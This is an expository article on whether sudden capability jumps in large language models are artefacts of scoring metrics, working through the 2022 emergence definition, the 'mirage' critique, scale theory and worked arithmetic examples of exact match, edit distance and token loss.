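# Whether jumps in neural network capability are artefacts of the metric, and when a change of metric is trivial

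## What it means to say that a capability jumps

Large language models are neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. As developers build bigger models, scores on most tests rise gradually. On some tests, though, the score stays at zero, or at the level of blind guessing, across a wide range of model sizes and then climbs steeply. A standard example is GPT-3, a family of models that OpenAI released in 2020. According to Google's *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* (2022), GPT-3's score on adding numbers of several digits stayed flat from 100 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) up to 13 billion, where it rose sharply.

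A jump is a stretch of little or no improvement followed by a large improvement over a short range of scale. Researchers disagree about whether jumps happen inside the models or come from how people score the answers. People choose the scoring rule, and the same answers can produce a smooth curve under a different rule.

### The 2022 definition and its two parts

Most of the literature starts from Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), who in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* call an ability emergent "if it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They describe performance as staying near random up to some threshold of scale and then rising well above random, and they infer that nobody could have predicted the ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, describe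 the 2022 definition as the most used in academic work. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still repeats it, but notes that the suddenness is contested.

The one-sentence definition is too broad on its own. A network with one or two parameters can't do anything, so almost any task counts as emergent if the smallest model is small enough. Jason Wei, the lead author, grants this in a later blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. The definition also doesn't include speed, so an ability that rose evenly from absent to present across six orders of magnitude of scale would qualify. People took notice because of two stronger properties, which Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) call sharpness and unpredictability in the best-known critique, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* Sharpness means that the ability goes from absent to present over a very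 short range of scale, and unpredictability means that nobody can say beforehand where that range lies.

Sharpness and unpredictability are separate properties. Water turns to ice sharply but predictably, while a slow improvement can begin at a scale no one expected. Wei and colleagues link the two by arguing that because the ability is missing in small models, extrapolation cannot predict it. That is true if extrapolation means extending the flat line of scores, but it leaves open whether the rise could have been predicted from something else in the small models' outputs.

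Applying the label takes some judgement too. Wei and colleagues sorted the 210 tasks of BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of tests for language models, into emergent and other kinds. Because "near-random" has no exact boundary, two of them did the sorting by hand and labelled a task emergent only if they agreed. Wei's companion list, *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, shows how freely the term spread.

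### How a capability curve is made

To plot a capability curve, researchers first give a model a task, such as a few hundred addition problems. They often include a couple of solved examples in the same input as each problem, which is called few-shot prompting and involves no further training. They then use a metric, a rule that turns the model's outputs into a single score. They repeat this with models of the same family, which are built alike but differ in size, and graph the scores against a scale variable. This can be the number of parameters, the training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOPs), the number of training steps, the model's prediction error on ordinary text, or the date.

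The horizontal axis is usually logarithmic, so each equal step to the right multiplies the model's size by the same factor. Wei defends this choice by arguing that developers enlarge their models by multiples. He also redrew the GPT-3 arithmetic curve on a linear axis and found the same spike between 7 and 13 billion parameters, though it was harder to read.

These plots have few points. Wei and colleagues had eight sizes of GPT-3, four of DeepMind's Gopher and three of Google's PaLM. The largest Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, used about 43 times the training compute of the next largest, which had 7 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects, the 7-billion model scored around 25 per cent, which is what guessing among four options gives, and the 280-billion model scored far above that. The score left its floor, the range in which a score stays at zero or at chance, somewhere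 in that 43-fold gap. With no model in between, the plot fits a sudden jump and a gradual rise equally well.

The same task can also have different thresholds in different model families. On the BIG-Bench arithmetic test, GPT-3 improved sharply at 13 billion parameters, while LaMDA, a Google model family, did so only at 68 billion. On 14 other BIG-Bench tasks, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and LaMDA with 137 billion stay near chance, while PaLM beats chance with 62 billion. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data and differences in design as possible reasons.

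### One wrong sum, scored several ways

The first difficulty in saying that a capability jumps is the metric. For example, the correct answer to 4217 + 2568 is 6785, but a mid-sized model writes 6775, which is the result of not carrying the one. Suppose for simplicity that each digit is one token.

Exact match gives 1 if the whole answer is correct and 0 otherwise, so 6775 earns 0 when the correct answer is 6785. Token edit distance counts the tokens one must add, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the correct one. Here it is 1, and lower is better. A third method uses the model's probabilities instead of its written answer. Before a language model writes a token, it assigns a probability to every candidate. An evaluator with access to these probabilities can supply the correct digits up to a given place and look up the probability of the correct next digit. Suppose this model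 gave 0.9 to the correct digit in three of the places and 0.3 to the 8 in the tens place, where it gave 7 a higher probability. The probability of the correct answer is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.9, or about 0.22.

Put a small model that guesses digits blindly on one side of it and a large model that gives 0.9 to every correct digit on the other:

| Model and its answer | Exact match | Token edit distance | Probability of 6785 | Cross-entropy loss per token |
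|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small: 3141 | 0 | 4 | 0.0001 | 2.30 |
| Mid-sized: 6775 | 0 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| Large: 6785 | 1 | 0 | 0.66 | 0.11 |

On this item, the small and mid-sized models do equally badly under exact match, and all the improvement comes with the largest model. The mid-sized model already shows most of the improvement when we measure token edit distance instead.

Token edit distance gives partial credit without regard to the size of the numerical error. The answers 9785 and 6775 are each one token away from 6785, though the first is off by 3,000 and the second by 10. If a model handled the whole four-digit answer as a single token, the edit distance for any four-digit reply could only be 0 or 1, which is equivalent to exact match with the scores reversed.

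Cross-entropy loss, shown in the last column, is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct next token. If a phone keyboard gives a probability of 50 per cent to the word its owner types next, the loss on that word is 0.69. At 1 per cent the loss is 4.6, and at 100 per cent it is zero. Developers train language models by reducing this loss, and Wei and colleagues note that its curves follow regular scaling laws over more than seven orders of magnitude. Much of the suspicion about jumps comes from that regularity, because when the loss falls so evenly, a sudden improvement in arithmetic looks like an artefact of the scoring.

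The usual metric for multiple-choice questions is again all or nothing. A model scores 1 if it gives the correct option its highest probability and 0 otherwise. A continuous alternative is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in a meteorology journal in 1950. It is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives a 70 per cent chance of rain scores (1 − 0.7)², or 0.09, if it rains, and 0.49 if it stays dry. If a model answering a two-option question raises its probability for the correct option from 0.49 to 0.51, its multiple-choice grade jumps from 0 to 1, but its Brier score improves only from 0.26 to 0.24.

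### What the numbers on a scale mean

The large model beats the small one on all these metrics, but how much of the improvement happened where depends on the metric. Comparing amounts of improvement requires knowing what a difference between two scores means. The standard vocabulary comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens's *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946). On an ordinal scale, only the order of the values has meaning, and any change that preserves the order is allowed. Stevens's classic example is the hardness of minerals. A more familiar one is a questionnaire that offers "agree" and "strongly agree". *On measurement scales neither ordinal nor interval* (Larroulet Philippi, 2021) contrasts such answers with degrees Celsius, because nobody knows how far apart the answers are.

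Celsius is an interval scale, which means that equal differences in degrees stand for equal differences in temperature. Converting to Fahrenheit changes the unit and the zero point but preserves this property, whereas squaring the numbers would destroy it. Stevens remarks that the linearity of an ordinal scale is "precisely the property which is open to question".

The percentage of sums a model solves is a good measure of how many it got right, but a less reliable measure of its skill at arithmetic. If one model goes from 10 to 20 per cent and another goes from 80 to 90, both have gained ten points, but we can't tell from the scores whether they have gained the same amount of skill. This matters for claims about jumps, because they compare a small gain in one place with a large gain in another.

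### The objection and the reply

The reparametrisation objection starts from the premise that a test score ranks models, but the gaps between its values have no fixed meaning. Replacing the score with a strictly increasing function of it therefore loses nothing, because the ranking stays the same. Such a function can turn any steadily rising curve into a straight line or a sharp jump, so "the ability jumped" and "the ability grew smoothly" both describe a choice of axis.

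People made both halves of this point in a LessWrong forum discussion titled *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage*, which Matthew Barnett opened in May 2023 to discuss the Stanford critique. Lewis (2026) goes further in *General capability*, arguing that nobody can call a new model a big leap or a small increment without a unit that always stands for the same amount of "how much better", and that AI has no such unit. Lizka (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, similarly argues that the slopes and inflection points people read off benchmark charts carry no information unless the scores have natural units, and most scores don't have them.

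A curve can bend in the range that matters, on an axis that people have good reason to use, even if another axis would straighten it. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares this to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the athlete's jump grows steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises steeply once that height comes near a metre. Both curves are correct, but the chance of clearing the hurdle is the more useful measure for someone who has to get over it.

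The strength of this reply depends on what makes an axis reasonable, and the two camps disagree about that, using nearly the same example. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* reports the Stanford group's view that 376 is a much better answer to 100 + 278 than −9.34, and that a metric should reflect this. Wei accepts only 38 as the answer to 15 + 23. He allows that 37 may be closer than −2.591, but thinks credit for closeness would be arbitrary and would not help to test whether a model can add. On LessWrong, one commenter argued that accuracy deserves priority because people chose it before they had seen any scaling results, whereas the smoothing metrics were introduced afterwards to explain the jumps away. Another found this argument weak, because one can easily want to give partial credit before knowing anything about emergence, and researchers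 may have overlooked it because people do not normally mark human students that way. This commenter thought that students are marked all or nothing mostly because finer marking takes more work and nobody can read probabilities off a student, and that the practice has little to do with how best to measure performance.

People in these exchanges tend to confuse re-expressing a score with replacing the metric. Re-expressing a score means applying an increasing function to it, which adds no information. A replacement metric uses information that the old score discarded. For example, switching from exact match to token edit distance takes into account how many digits were right. The objection as stated above concerns re-expression, but most of the evidence that people cite for it comes from replacement metrics.

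The objection also applies more strongly to sharpness than to unpredictability, the two parts of the definition. Sharpness describes a curve's shape, which depends on the axes. Unpredictability concerns what somebody could have known before training the larger model. As one LessWrong commenter noted, the ability to straighten any rising curve in retrospect has no bearing on whether one can forecast it.

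Wei and colleagues warned in 2022 that exact match can make small, compounding gains look like emergence, and they checked the cross-entropy loss on six BIG-Bench tasks with apparent jumps. On all six, the loss was already improving in small models, but the official score did not register it. Yet the loss curves gave no straightforward way to predict the scale at which the official score would rise.

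### Seeing an ability coming

Whether a jump can be predicted matters most in practice. A commenter in the same LessWrong discussion imagines two forecasts. In the first, language models will suddenly become competent at breaking into computers at 10²⁸ FLOPs of training, and in the second, this will happen at some level of training that nobody can name in advance. Both describe a sharp jump, but the commenter would worry far more about the second. A developer who knows the threshold can run tests and prepare defences before training reaches it.

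Flat curves have misled researchers into suspecting a limit of the method when models only needed more scale. GPT-3 scored no better than chance in the one-shot setting on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even at 175 billion parameters. Its developers suggested that the architecture and training objective might be the cause, and proposed training a model of a different design. PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the major architectural changes they had suggested. The same mistake would be more serious with a dangerous ability, and Wei and colleagues list inadvertent deception and the synthesis of harmful content among the behaviours that might appear only in future models.

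A smoother metric helps predict the outcome people care about only if someone can convert the metric into that outcome. One sceptic on LessWrong did not know what to do with a straight line of perplexity (a measure of prediction error that rises and falls with cross-entropy loss), because they did not know at what perplexity a model could rework a codebase by itself or develop a new pathogen. Wei calls a smooth metric that stands in for a more important one a surrogate metric. He considers a surrogate very significant if it lets researchers predict the more important score, but as of 2023 he had seen no substantial evidence that a surrogate could predict exact-match or multiple-choice scores.

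## What changing the scale can and cannot do to a curve

The reparametrisation objection rests on a short proof. Let f be a strictly increasing, continuous curve that gives a model's score at each value x of the scale variable. Because f never takes the same value twice, it has an inverse, f⁻¹, which is also strictly increasing and maps each score back to its x. If we replace every score by f⁻¹ of that score, the new curve is f⁻¹(f(x)) = x, a straight line.

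A change of scale can also turn a straight line into a jump. If the score equals x, and h is any strictly increasing function with the shape of a jump, then replacing every score s with h(s) turns the line into the curve h(x).

Suppose five models, each ten times larger than the last, score 2, 12, 50, 88 and 98 per cent. The curve is S-shaped. The log-odds of a score s is the natural logarithm of s/(1 − s). In log-odds, the same results are −3.9, −2.0, 0, 2.0 and 3.9, which lie almost on a straight line. Now suppose five other models score 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent, which is a steady climb. Raising these scores, as fractions, to the tenth power gives 0.0, 0.0, 0.1, 2.8 and 34.9 per cent. Someone who saw only these transformed scores would report a jump at the largest model.

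In a 2023 LessWrong discussion, one commenter thought it unreasonable to require a break in the curve before calling an ability emergent. An S-curve on a reasonable metric was enough, the commenter argued, even if it could be reparametrised to look linear. Going by a description of the Stanford paper, the commenter suspected a mathematical sleight of hand. Another replied that the opposite critique was just as easy to make, since one could re-express a metric that looks linear until it looks non-linear and call the result emergent. This commenter argued that if emergence only means rising non-linearly, any claim about it becomes trivial.

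The claim that an ability grows non-linearly and the claim that it really grows linearly are both empty until someone gives a reason for the choice of scale. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) makes the related complaint that it would be unfortunate if the steepness of a curve on a graph decided whether a property counts as emergent.

The proof also has limited use in forecasting, because the straightening function is derived from the curve, which must therefore already be known. If the best model so far scores 12 per cent, the data determine the function up to 12 per cent and leave it free above that. One of the LessWrong commenters expected S-curves to be extremely hard to predict before their inflection point, where the rise begins to slow, particularly when nothing guarantees that the curve is literally a logistic function (the standard formula for an S-curve). The early part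 of a logistic curve is nearly exponential, so scores of 0.5, 1 and 2 per cent fit a curve that levels off at 30 per cent about as well as one that levels off at 100.

### What no re-expression can remove

A strictly increasing function preserves which scores are higher and which are equal, so it preserves any feature of a curve that depends only on those comparisons. The table gives five such features, with made-up scores for successive model sizes.

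| Feature | Scores in per cent | What stays the same under every re-expression |
|---|---|---|
| Order | 10, 20, 50, 80 | The fourth model is the best and the first is the worst |
| Truly flat floor | 0, 0, 0, 40 | Three equal values come before a higher one |
| Break in the curve | Up to 20 below a certain size, at least 60 from that size on | No model of any size lands between the two levels |
| Fall followed by a rise | 50, 30, 40, 70 | The second model is the worst |
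| Two curves that cross | Family A: 20, 40, 60; family B: 10, 45, 80 | A leads at the first size, B at the other two |

A measured zero is weaker evidence of a true floor than it looks, because the smallest score above zero on a test of 200 problems is half a per cent. A model that can solve one problem in a thousand has an 82 per cent chance of solving none of the 200. Schaeffer and colleagues call this limit the resolution of the test and count it among the causes of apparent jumps. Suppose a much longer test found that the three models on the floor really score 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 per cent. A logarithmic axis would then show their scores as a steady climb, though no re-expression can separate scores that are equal.

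Some reported floors persist under finer scoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, on MMLU and on C-Eval, a similar test in Chinese. Accuracy, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score all began to improve markedly only after the pre-training loss fell below a threshold. The probability and the Brier score vary continuously, so marking answers as right or wrong can't explain that floor.

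Changing the scale can make a break in a curve look small but cannot close it. If no model scores between 20 and 60, a function that compresses that range still leaves a narrow gap with no models in it. When a study has only a few model sizes, it is hard to tell whether a curve has a break at all, and Schaeffer and colleagues list the sparse sampling of large models as another cause of apparent jumps.

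Comparing curves that cross requires applying the same function to both families, since separate functions could put either family on top. Even with the same function, rescaling can change whether the lead grows. If family A goes from 10 to 20 per cent while family B goes from 20 to 40, B's lead doubles in percentage points but stays constant on a logarithmic axis.

A kink is a point where a curve's slope changes abruptly but the curve doesn't break. Suppose the score rises by 1 point per step until it reaches 20, and by 3 points per step afterwards. A smooth re-expression, one with a definite non-zero slope at every score, multiplies the slopes just before and just after the kink by the same number, so the second is still three times the first. Removing the kink requires a function with its own kink at exactly 20, which cuts every gain above that score to a third. Such a function is strictly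 increasing and therefore legitimate on an ordinal scale, but nobody would choose it without having seen the data.

### What does not survive

Curvature and the relative size of steps depend entirely on the choice of function. Four models that score 10, 20, 40 and 80 per cent can illustrate any story about pace:

| Scale | Values | Steps | Apparent trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 10, 20, 40, 80 | 10, 20, 40 | Speeding up |
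| Logarithm to base 2 of the percentage | 3.3, 4.3, 5.3, 6.3 | 1, 1, 1 | Steady |
| −100 divided by the percentage | −10, −5, −2.5, −1.25 | 5, 2.5, 1.25 | Slowing down |

All three columns rise with the score, so they rank the models identically. Someone who prefers the percentage needs to argue for it, for example on the grounds that each solved problem saves the same amount of work.

Re-expressing the score can change whether an improvement counts as "little" or "large" in the definition of a jump, but "no improvement" remains no improvement. It does not affect the "short range", which lies on the horizontal axis, though people can re-express that axis too, for instance by taking logarithms of the parameter count. A claim that an ability jumped is therefore most secure when it rests on an exactly flat floor or a break in the curve, and weakest when it rests on comparing a small gain with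 a large one.

Berti and colleagues dispute that emergent abilities disappear in the Stanford analysis by Schaeffer and colleagues, and base their argument on its switch away from a linear vertical axis. One figure in that analysis does use a logarithmic axis, with accuracy running from one in a million to one. The axis alone neither supports nor refutes emergence, because it shows the same scores in the same order. The extra test problems behind the figure are a different kind of evidence, because the small models could still have scored zero with them, and no choice of axis would have raised those scores.

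### One function that straightens many tasks

Anyone can straighten one curve. Straightening many curves with the same function is harder, and whether it succeeds depends on the data.

Suppose a single function g turns the curves of two tasks, f₁ and f₂, into straight lines, with g(f₁(x)) = a₁x + b₁ and g(f₂(x)) = a₂x + b₂. Inverting g gives f₂(x) = f₁((a₂x + b₂ − b₁)/a₁), so the second curve must be the first curve shifted and stretched or compressed horizontally. Most pairs of rising curves are not related this way. If one score grows as x² and another as 2ˣ, taking the square root straightens the first but leaves the second curved, and taking the logarithm does the reverse.

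If a single function fitted on ten tasks also straightens the curve for an eleventh, it has captured a regularity in how models improve, because such a function might not have existed. The evidence is weaker when each curve has only three or four noisy points, since many functions will then make the curves look roughly straight.

In the LessWrong thread, a sceptic complained that the Stanford approach used a different metric for each jump it explained away. A defender predicted that if people applied token edit distance and the Brier score unchanged to new benchmarks, most progress would again look continuous, which would at least partly refute the charge of fitting curves after the fact. The sceptic later asked what those metrics had successfully predicted in the two and a half years since. Both rightly judged the metrics by whether they work unchanged on new cases, which is a separate question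 from whether they are natural.

### Re-expression and replacement metrics

Everything so far concerns functions of the score itself. Token edit distance is usually a replacement metric, because it gives different scores to wrong answers that get the same score under exact match, such as 3141 and 6775 in the addition example. No function of the exact-match score could do that, because a function gives one output for each input.

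The same holds for averages over a whole test. Suppose two models each solve half of a set of problems with five-digit answers. On the other half, one model gets one digit wrong in each answer, while the other gets all five wrong. Their accuracy is the same, but their average edit distances are 0.5 and 2.5.

A re-expression can be undone, but exact match discards information. An evaluator can calculate the expected exact-match score from the token probabilities, but can't recover the probabilities from the exact-match score alone. Straightening a curve is therefore not simply the reverse of bending it. When the smooth curve comes from finer information and the jump comes from discarding that information, the smooth curve describes the models' outputs more completely, even if a user cares about the coarser score.

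Rescoring old answers with a new metric is informative because it might not show any improvement among the small models. Under token edit distance, for example, they might all still get four digits out of four wrong. If they do improve, that is a discovery about their answers. But if a researcher chose the log-odds of a model's score because they form a line, the line is not evidence about the model.

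But the extra information isn't always about skill. Suppose a model can do no better than chance on questions with four options. If it assigns all the probability to one option picked at random, it is right a quarter of the time. The multiple-choice Brier score, where lower is better, adds up the squared errors over all the options. A confident correct answer scores 0 and a confident wrong one scores 2, so this model averages 1.5. If the model instead gives each option a probability of 25 per cent, it scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. The score has halved because the model is no longer overconfident, although it is no better at identifying the correct answer.

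Edit distance has a similar weakness. A model that replies to 4217 + 2568 with one irrelevant word is 4 edits away from the correct answer. A model that has learnt to reply with four random digits will sometimes match digits by luck, so its average distance is at most 3.6. Part of the smooth improvement in a small model may therefore come from learning the format of an answer.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) proposes a continuous metric that stays close to exact match: the largest loss on any single token of the correct answer. The mid-sized model that answered 6775 scores 1.20, its loss on the tens digit, where the correct 8 had a probability of 0.3. If the largest loss is below 0.69, every correct token has a probability above one half, so a model that always writes its most probable token will get the whole answer right.

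The metric gives no credit for three good digits if the fourth is very poor, so it keeps the all-or-nothing character of exact match. It also changes continuously whenever the token losses do, so it can't introduce a break of its own. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* used this metric on an addition task and still found that the results of separate training runs formed clusters, so the hard cut-off in exact match was not the only source of the clustering.

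### The model behind the mirage argument

Schaeffer and colleagues support their case with a small four-step mathematical model in which steady improvement on single tokens produces an apparent jump in performance on whole answers.

1. The cross-entropy loss per token falls as a power law in the number of parameters N. The loss is (N/c)^α, where c is a positive constant and α is a negative exponent. At N = c the loss is 1. With α = −0.5, a model four times larger has half the loss.
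2. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct token. That probability is therefore p = exp(−(N/c)^α), which climbs towards 1 as the model grows.
3. If an answer has L tokens and each is correct with probability p independently of the others, the whole answer is correct with probability p^L. This is the expected exact-match accuracy.
4. The expected number of wrong tokens is L(1 − p), which approximates the token edit distance.

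The formulas give the following values for a five-token answer. The last column shows the required model size, in multiples of c, if α is −0.5.

| Probability p of each correct token | Exact-match accuracy p⁵ | Edit distance 5(1 − p) | Model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 2.5 | 2c |
| 0.7 | 0.17 | 1.5 | 8c |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.5 | 90c |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.25 | 380c |

If an answer is five tokens long and errors on each token are independent, raising the probability of getting each token right from 0.5 to 0.7 removes one expected error, and so does raising it from 0.7 to 0.9. Under exact match, though, the first gain adds 14 percentage points of accuracy and the second adds 42. At a token probability of 0.5, exact-match accuracy is about 3 per cent, which might show up as zero on a test with a few dozen problems.

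In this model, edit distance is accuracy on a different scale. If the accuracy is A, then p is the L-th root of A, and the edit distance is L(1 − A^(1/L)). It always falls as accuracy rises, so the two metrics rank models in the same order. This is probably why people treat the Stanford argument and the reparametrisation objection as the same. On real outputs, models with equal accuracy can have different edit distances, as did the two models with distances of 0.5 and 2.5.

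The model's predictions differ from measured results because its assumptions are false, as "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" partly acknowledges. The paper says the power law need not hold exactly, and it concedes in a footnote that tokens are not really independent, though the approximation matches the reported jumps qualitatively. In arithmetic, for instance, a missed carry can make neighbouring digits wrong together. In the extreme case where all five digits are right or wrong together, a token probability of 0.9 gives an accuracy of 0.9, instead of the 0.59 predicted by assuming independence.

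Defining p as the probability of a correct token given that all the earlier ones are correct partly repairs the independence assumption, because the rules of probability then make the product exact. This leaves the important assumption that p is the same at every position and on every problem. Suppose that model A gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 throughout a test, while model B gives it 0.1 on half the problems and 0.8 on the rest. A has the higher average, 0.50 against 0.45, but for two-token answers A's expected accuracy is 25 per cent and B's is 32.5 per cent. Switching from tokens to whole answers reverses the ranking, which a re-expression cannot do.

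### A longer answer moves the curve without steepening it

The formula for accuracy comes from Schaeffer and colleagues, but the following derivation of a limit on how much it can explain is not theirs.

Substituting the expression for p into p^L gives an accuracy of exp(−L(N/c)^α) on an answer of L tokens. Moving the factor L inside the bracket turns this into exp(−(N/c′)^α), where c′ = c × L^(1/|α|) because α is negative. This is the formula for a single token with a larger constant.

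On a logarithmic horizontal axis, multiplying the constant shifts the curve to the right without changing its shape. With α = −0.5, lengthening the answer from one token to five shifts the curve by a factor of 25 in model size, and lengthening it from one to twenty shifts it by a factor of 400. On a linear axis, the same multiplication stretches the curve sideways, so the rise for a long answer covers a wider range of parameter counts and is less steep.

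This seems to clash with the Stanford figures, in which longer answers do look more sudden. The explanation lies in which part of the curve falls within the range of models tested. Here are the accuracies for three answer lengths, again with α = −0.5:

| Tokens in the answer | N = c | N = 10c | N = 100c | N = 1,000c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 73% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 21% | 61% | 85% |
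| 20 | 0.0000002% | 0.2% | 14% | 53% |

In a study of models between c and 100c, the curve for one token is gentle and bends downwards, while the curve for twenty tokens has two results at the floor and then rises. The single-token curve has an equally flat beginning, but it lies among models too small to be in the study. Switching from one token to twenty moves the start of the rise into the range tested.

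In this model the share of correct tokens is p, so the curve for token edit distance is the exact-match curve for a one-token answer. Switching from exact match to edit distance shifts the curve left by a factor of L^(1/|α|), which makes the improvement among smaller models visible. It does not make the rise more gradual on a logarithmic axis.

A researcher can also test the formula by plotting −ln(−ln A) against the natural logarithm (ln) of model size, where A is the accuracy as a fraction. This function of A is strictly increasing, and under the formula it turns the curve for every answer length into a straight line with slope |α|. Each doubling of the answer length lowers the line by 0.69. If the lines for real addition scores are steeper for longer answers, something besides the multiplication of token probabilities is affecting the scores.

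### How fast the loss has to fall

Since accuracy is exp(−L × loss), L times the loss is 2.303 when accuracy is 10 per cent and 0.105 when it is 90 per cent. The loss per token must therefore fall by a factor of about 22 for accuracy to rise from 10 to 90 per cent, whatever the length of the answer and whether or not the loss follows a power law. For a rise from 1 to 50 per cent, which many people would already call a jump, the loss must fall by a factor of 6.6.

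If the loss does follow a power law, the model has to grow by these ratios raised to the power 1/\|α\|:

| Exponent \|α\| | Growth in N for 10% to 90% | Growth in N for 1% to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 times | 6.6 times |
| 0.5 | 480 times | 44 times |
| 0.1 | 25 trillion times | 170 million times |

Schaeffer and colleagues had access to four sizes of GPT-3, and the largest two had 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, a ratio of 26. A rise from 1 to 50 per cent could occur between these two sizes if |α| was at least 0.58, and a rise from 10 to 90 per cent would need an |α| of about 0.95. A rise from 1 to 50 per cent between 7 and 13 billion parameters would need an |α| of about 3, at which doubling the model's size cuts the loss on the task to an eighth.

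Loss on ordinary text can't fall at close to these rates for long. With an exponent of 0.5, it would shrink about 3,000-fold over seven orders of magnitude of scale. A model that began with a loss of 5 per token would then give the correct next token a probability of about 99.8 per cent throughout novels, news reports and conversations. Ordinary text isn't that predictable, so the exponent for text as a whole must be much smaller. With an exponent of 0.1, the loss would fall only fivefold over the same range.

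The loss on a particular task may fall much faster than the loss on text in general. The question fully determines the answer to a sum, so a model can in principle bring its loss on the answer close to zero, while ordinary text always contains choices that nobody can foresee. An exponent of 0.5 or 1 for addition isn't absurd, but researchers have to measure it on addition rather than borrow it from the smooth curve for general text. If they found that the task loss drops 22-fold between two neighbouring model sizes, the loss curve itself would need explaining, because the change would already be abrupt before anyone applied exact match.

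These limits apply to metrics that multiply token probabilities, but a metric with a hard cut-off can produce a much narrower rise. Suppose every question on a two-option test is equally difficult for a model, and the probability of the correct option rises from 0.49 to 0.51 on all of them at the same model size. The multiple-choice grade then jumps from 0 to 100 per cent, although the model has hardly changed. If the questions differ in difficulty, the grade rises gradually because they cross the halfway mark at different sizes. The same applies to exact match when the model always writes its most probable token instead of sampling.

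The metric alone can thus explain why a score stays near zero while the models improve, and why scores on longer answers start to rise at larger model sizes. If the metric has a hard cut-off and the questions are very similar, it can also explain a rise over a narrow range of sizes. Requiring several tokens to be right cannot alone turn a slowly falling task loss into such a narrow rise. The choice of metric also cannot explain breaks or exactly flat floors when the metric varies continuously with the model's probabilities. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of neural networks, concludes that the choice of metric accounts for some reported jumps, but that sharp transitions also occur in continuous metrics and in the losses on individual examples.

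## Re-analyses of published jumps

The Stanford paper by Schaeffer and colleagues contains four empirical studies that shaped the later dispute. The studies used models from 2022 or earlier, so they provide little evidence about what current systems can do, but they remain the main test of whether a metric can produce a jump and how often this has happened.

### Arithmetic on four sizes of GPT-3

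Schaeffer and colleagues tested the four GPT-3 models that OpenAI's public interface offered in March 2023, which had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. They asked the models to multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt. Under exact match, accuracy jumped on answers of four or five digits. When they scored the same answers by token edit distance, performance improved steadily with model size. The number of corrections needed grew roughly in proportion to the length of the answer.

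The answers were the same both times, so the difference between the two curves must come from the metric. The smaller models were improving, but their exact-match scores did not show it.

The evidence that the improvement was smooth is weaker. In the list by Wei and colleagues, addition and subtraction with four or five digits emerge in GPT-3 only at 175 billion parameters. The Stanford test thus had three models below the threshold and one at it, which had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest. Berti and colleagues see irregularities in the edit-distance curves for several answer lengths. They also object that Schaeffer and colleagues claim a qualitative match with their mathematical model without giving error bounds or statistical tests.

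The Stanford paper also calls the improvement predictable, but the researchers predicted only the general shape of the curves. They did not use the three smaller models to forecast the largest model's score.

### What a small test can miss

The second half of the GPT-3 study kept exact match as the metric but used more test problems to measure smaller differences in accuracy. The smallest measurable difference is one divided by the number of problems.

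Suppose a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right 30 per cent of the time, independently of the others. Its true exact-match accuracy is 0.3⁵, or 0.24 per cent. On a test of 100 problems, it has a 78 per cent chance of scoring zero. A researcher would need about 1,230 problems to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one correct answer.

The same 100 answers contain 500 digits. The model gets about 150 of them right, and blind guessing would get about 50. Counting correct digits can therefore distinguish the model from a guesser on a test where both score zero on exact match. Part of the advantage of token edit distance for small models comes from this larger number of observations.

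With the extra problems, all four GPT-3 models scored above chance on both tasks, and accuracy fell by a roughly constant factor with each additional digit. The smaller test had too few problems to detect such low accuracies, so they appeared as zeros and made performance look flat.

A model can score above chance without being able to add, though. A blind guess at a four-digit sum is right about once in 10,000 attempts, while a model that works out the first and last digits and guesses the two in the middle is right once in 100. The curve also stayed steep in the larger test. As Berti and colleagues read the plots, accuracy on the longer answers still went from under 10 per cent to nearly 100 per cent by the largest model.

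### Counting jumps on BIG-Bench

Most of the other models with reported jumps were private, so Schaeffer and colleagues used published BIG-Bench results. They reasoned that jumps caused by changes in ability should appear under every reasonable metric for a given task and model family, while jumps caused by scoring should appear mainly under a few metrics.

They looked for possible jumps with an emergence score that the makers of BIG-Bench had devised. It divides the gap between a family's best and worst results by the median step between neighbouring model sizes, and it is negative if the best result comes before the worst. Some made-up results, in per cent except for the last column, show how it behaves:

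| Results for successive sizes | Best minus worst | Median step | Emergence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 30, 60, 90 | 90 | 30 | 3 |
| 5, 10, 20, 90 | 85 | 10 | 8.5 |
| 0, 1, 0, 1, 90 | 90 | 1 | 90 |
| 0, 0.5, 0, 0.5, 90 | 90 | 0.5 | 180 |

The last two rows contain practically the same jump, but the score doubles because the results at the floor are less noisy. The score also depends on the number of models. With only three sizes it can't exceed 2, and a sudden jump (0, 0, 80) scores 1.4 while a steady rise (0, 40, 80) scores 2.

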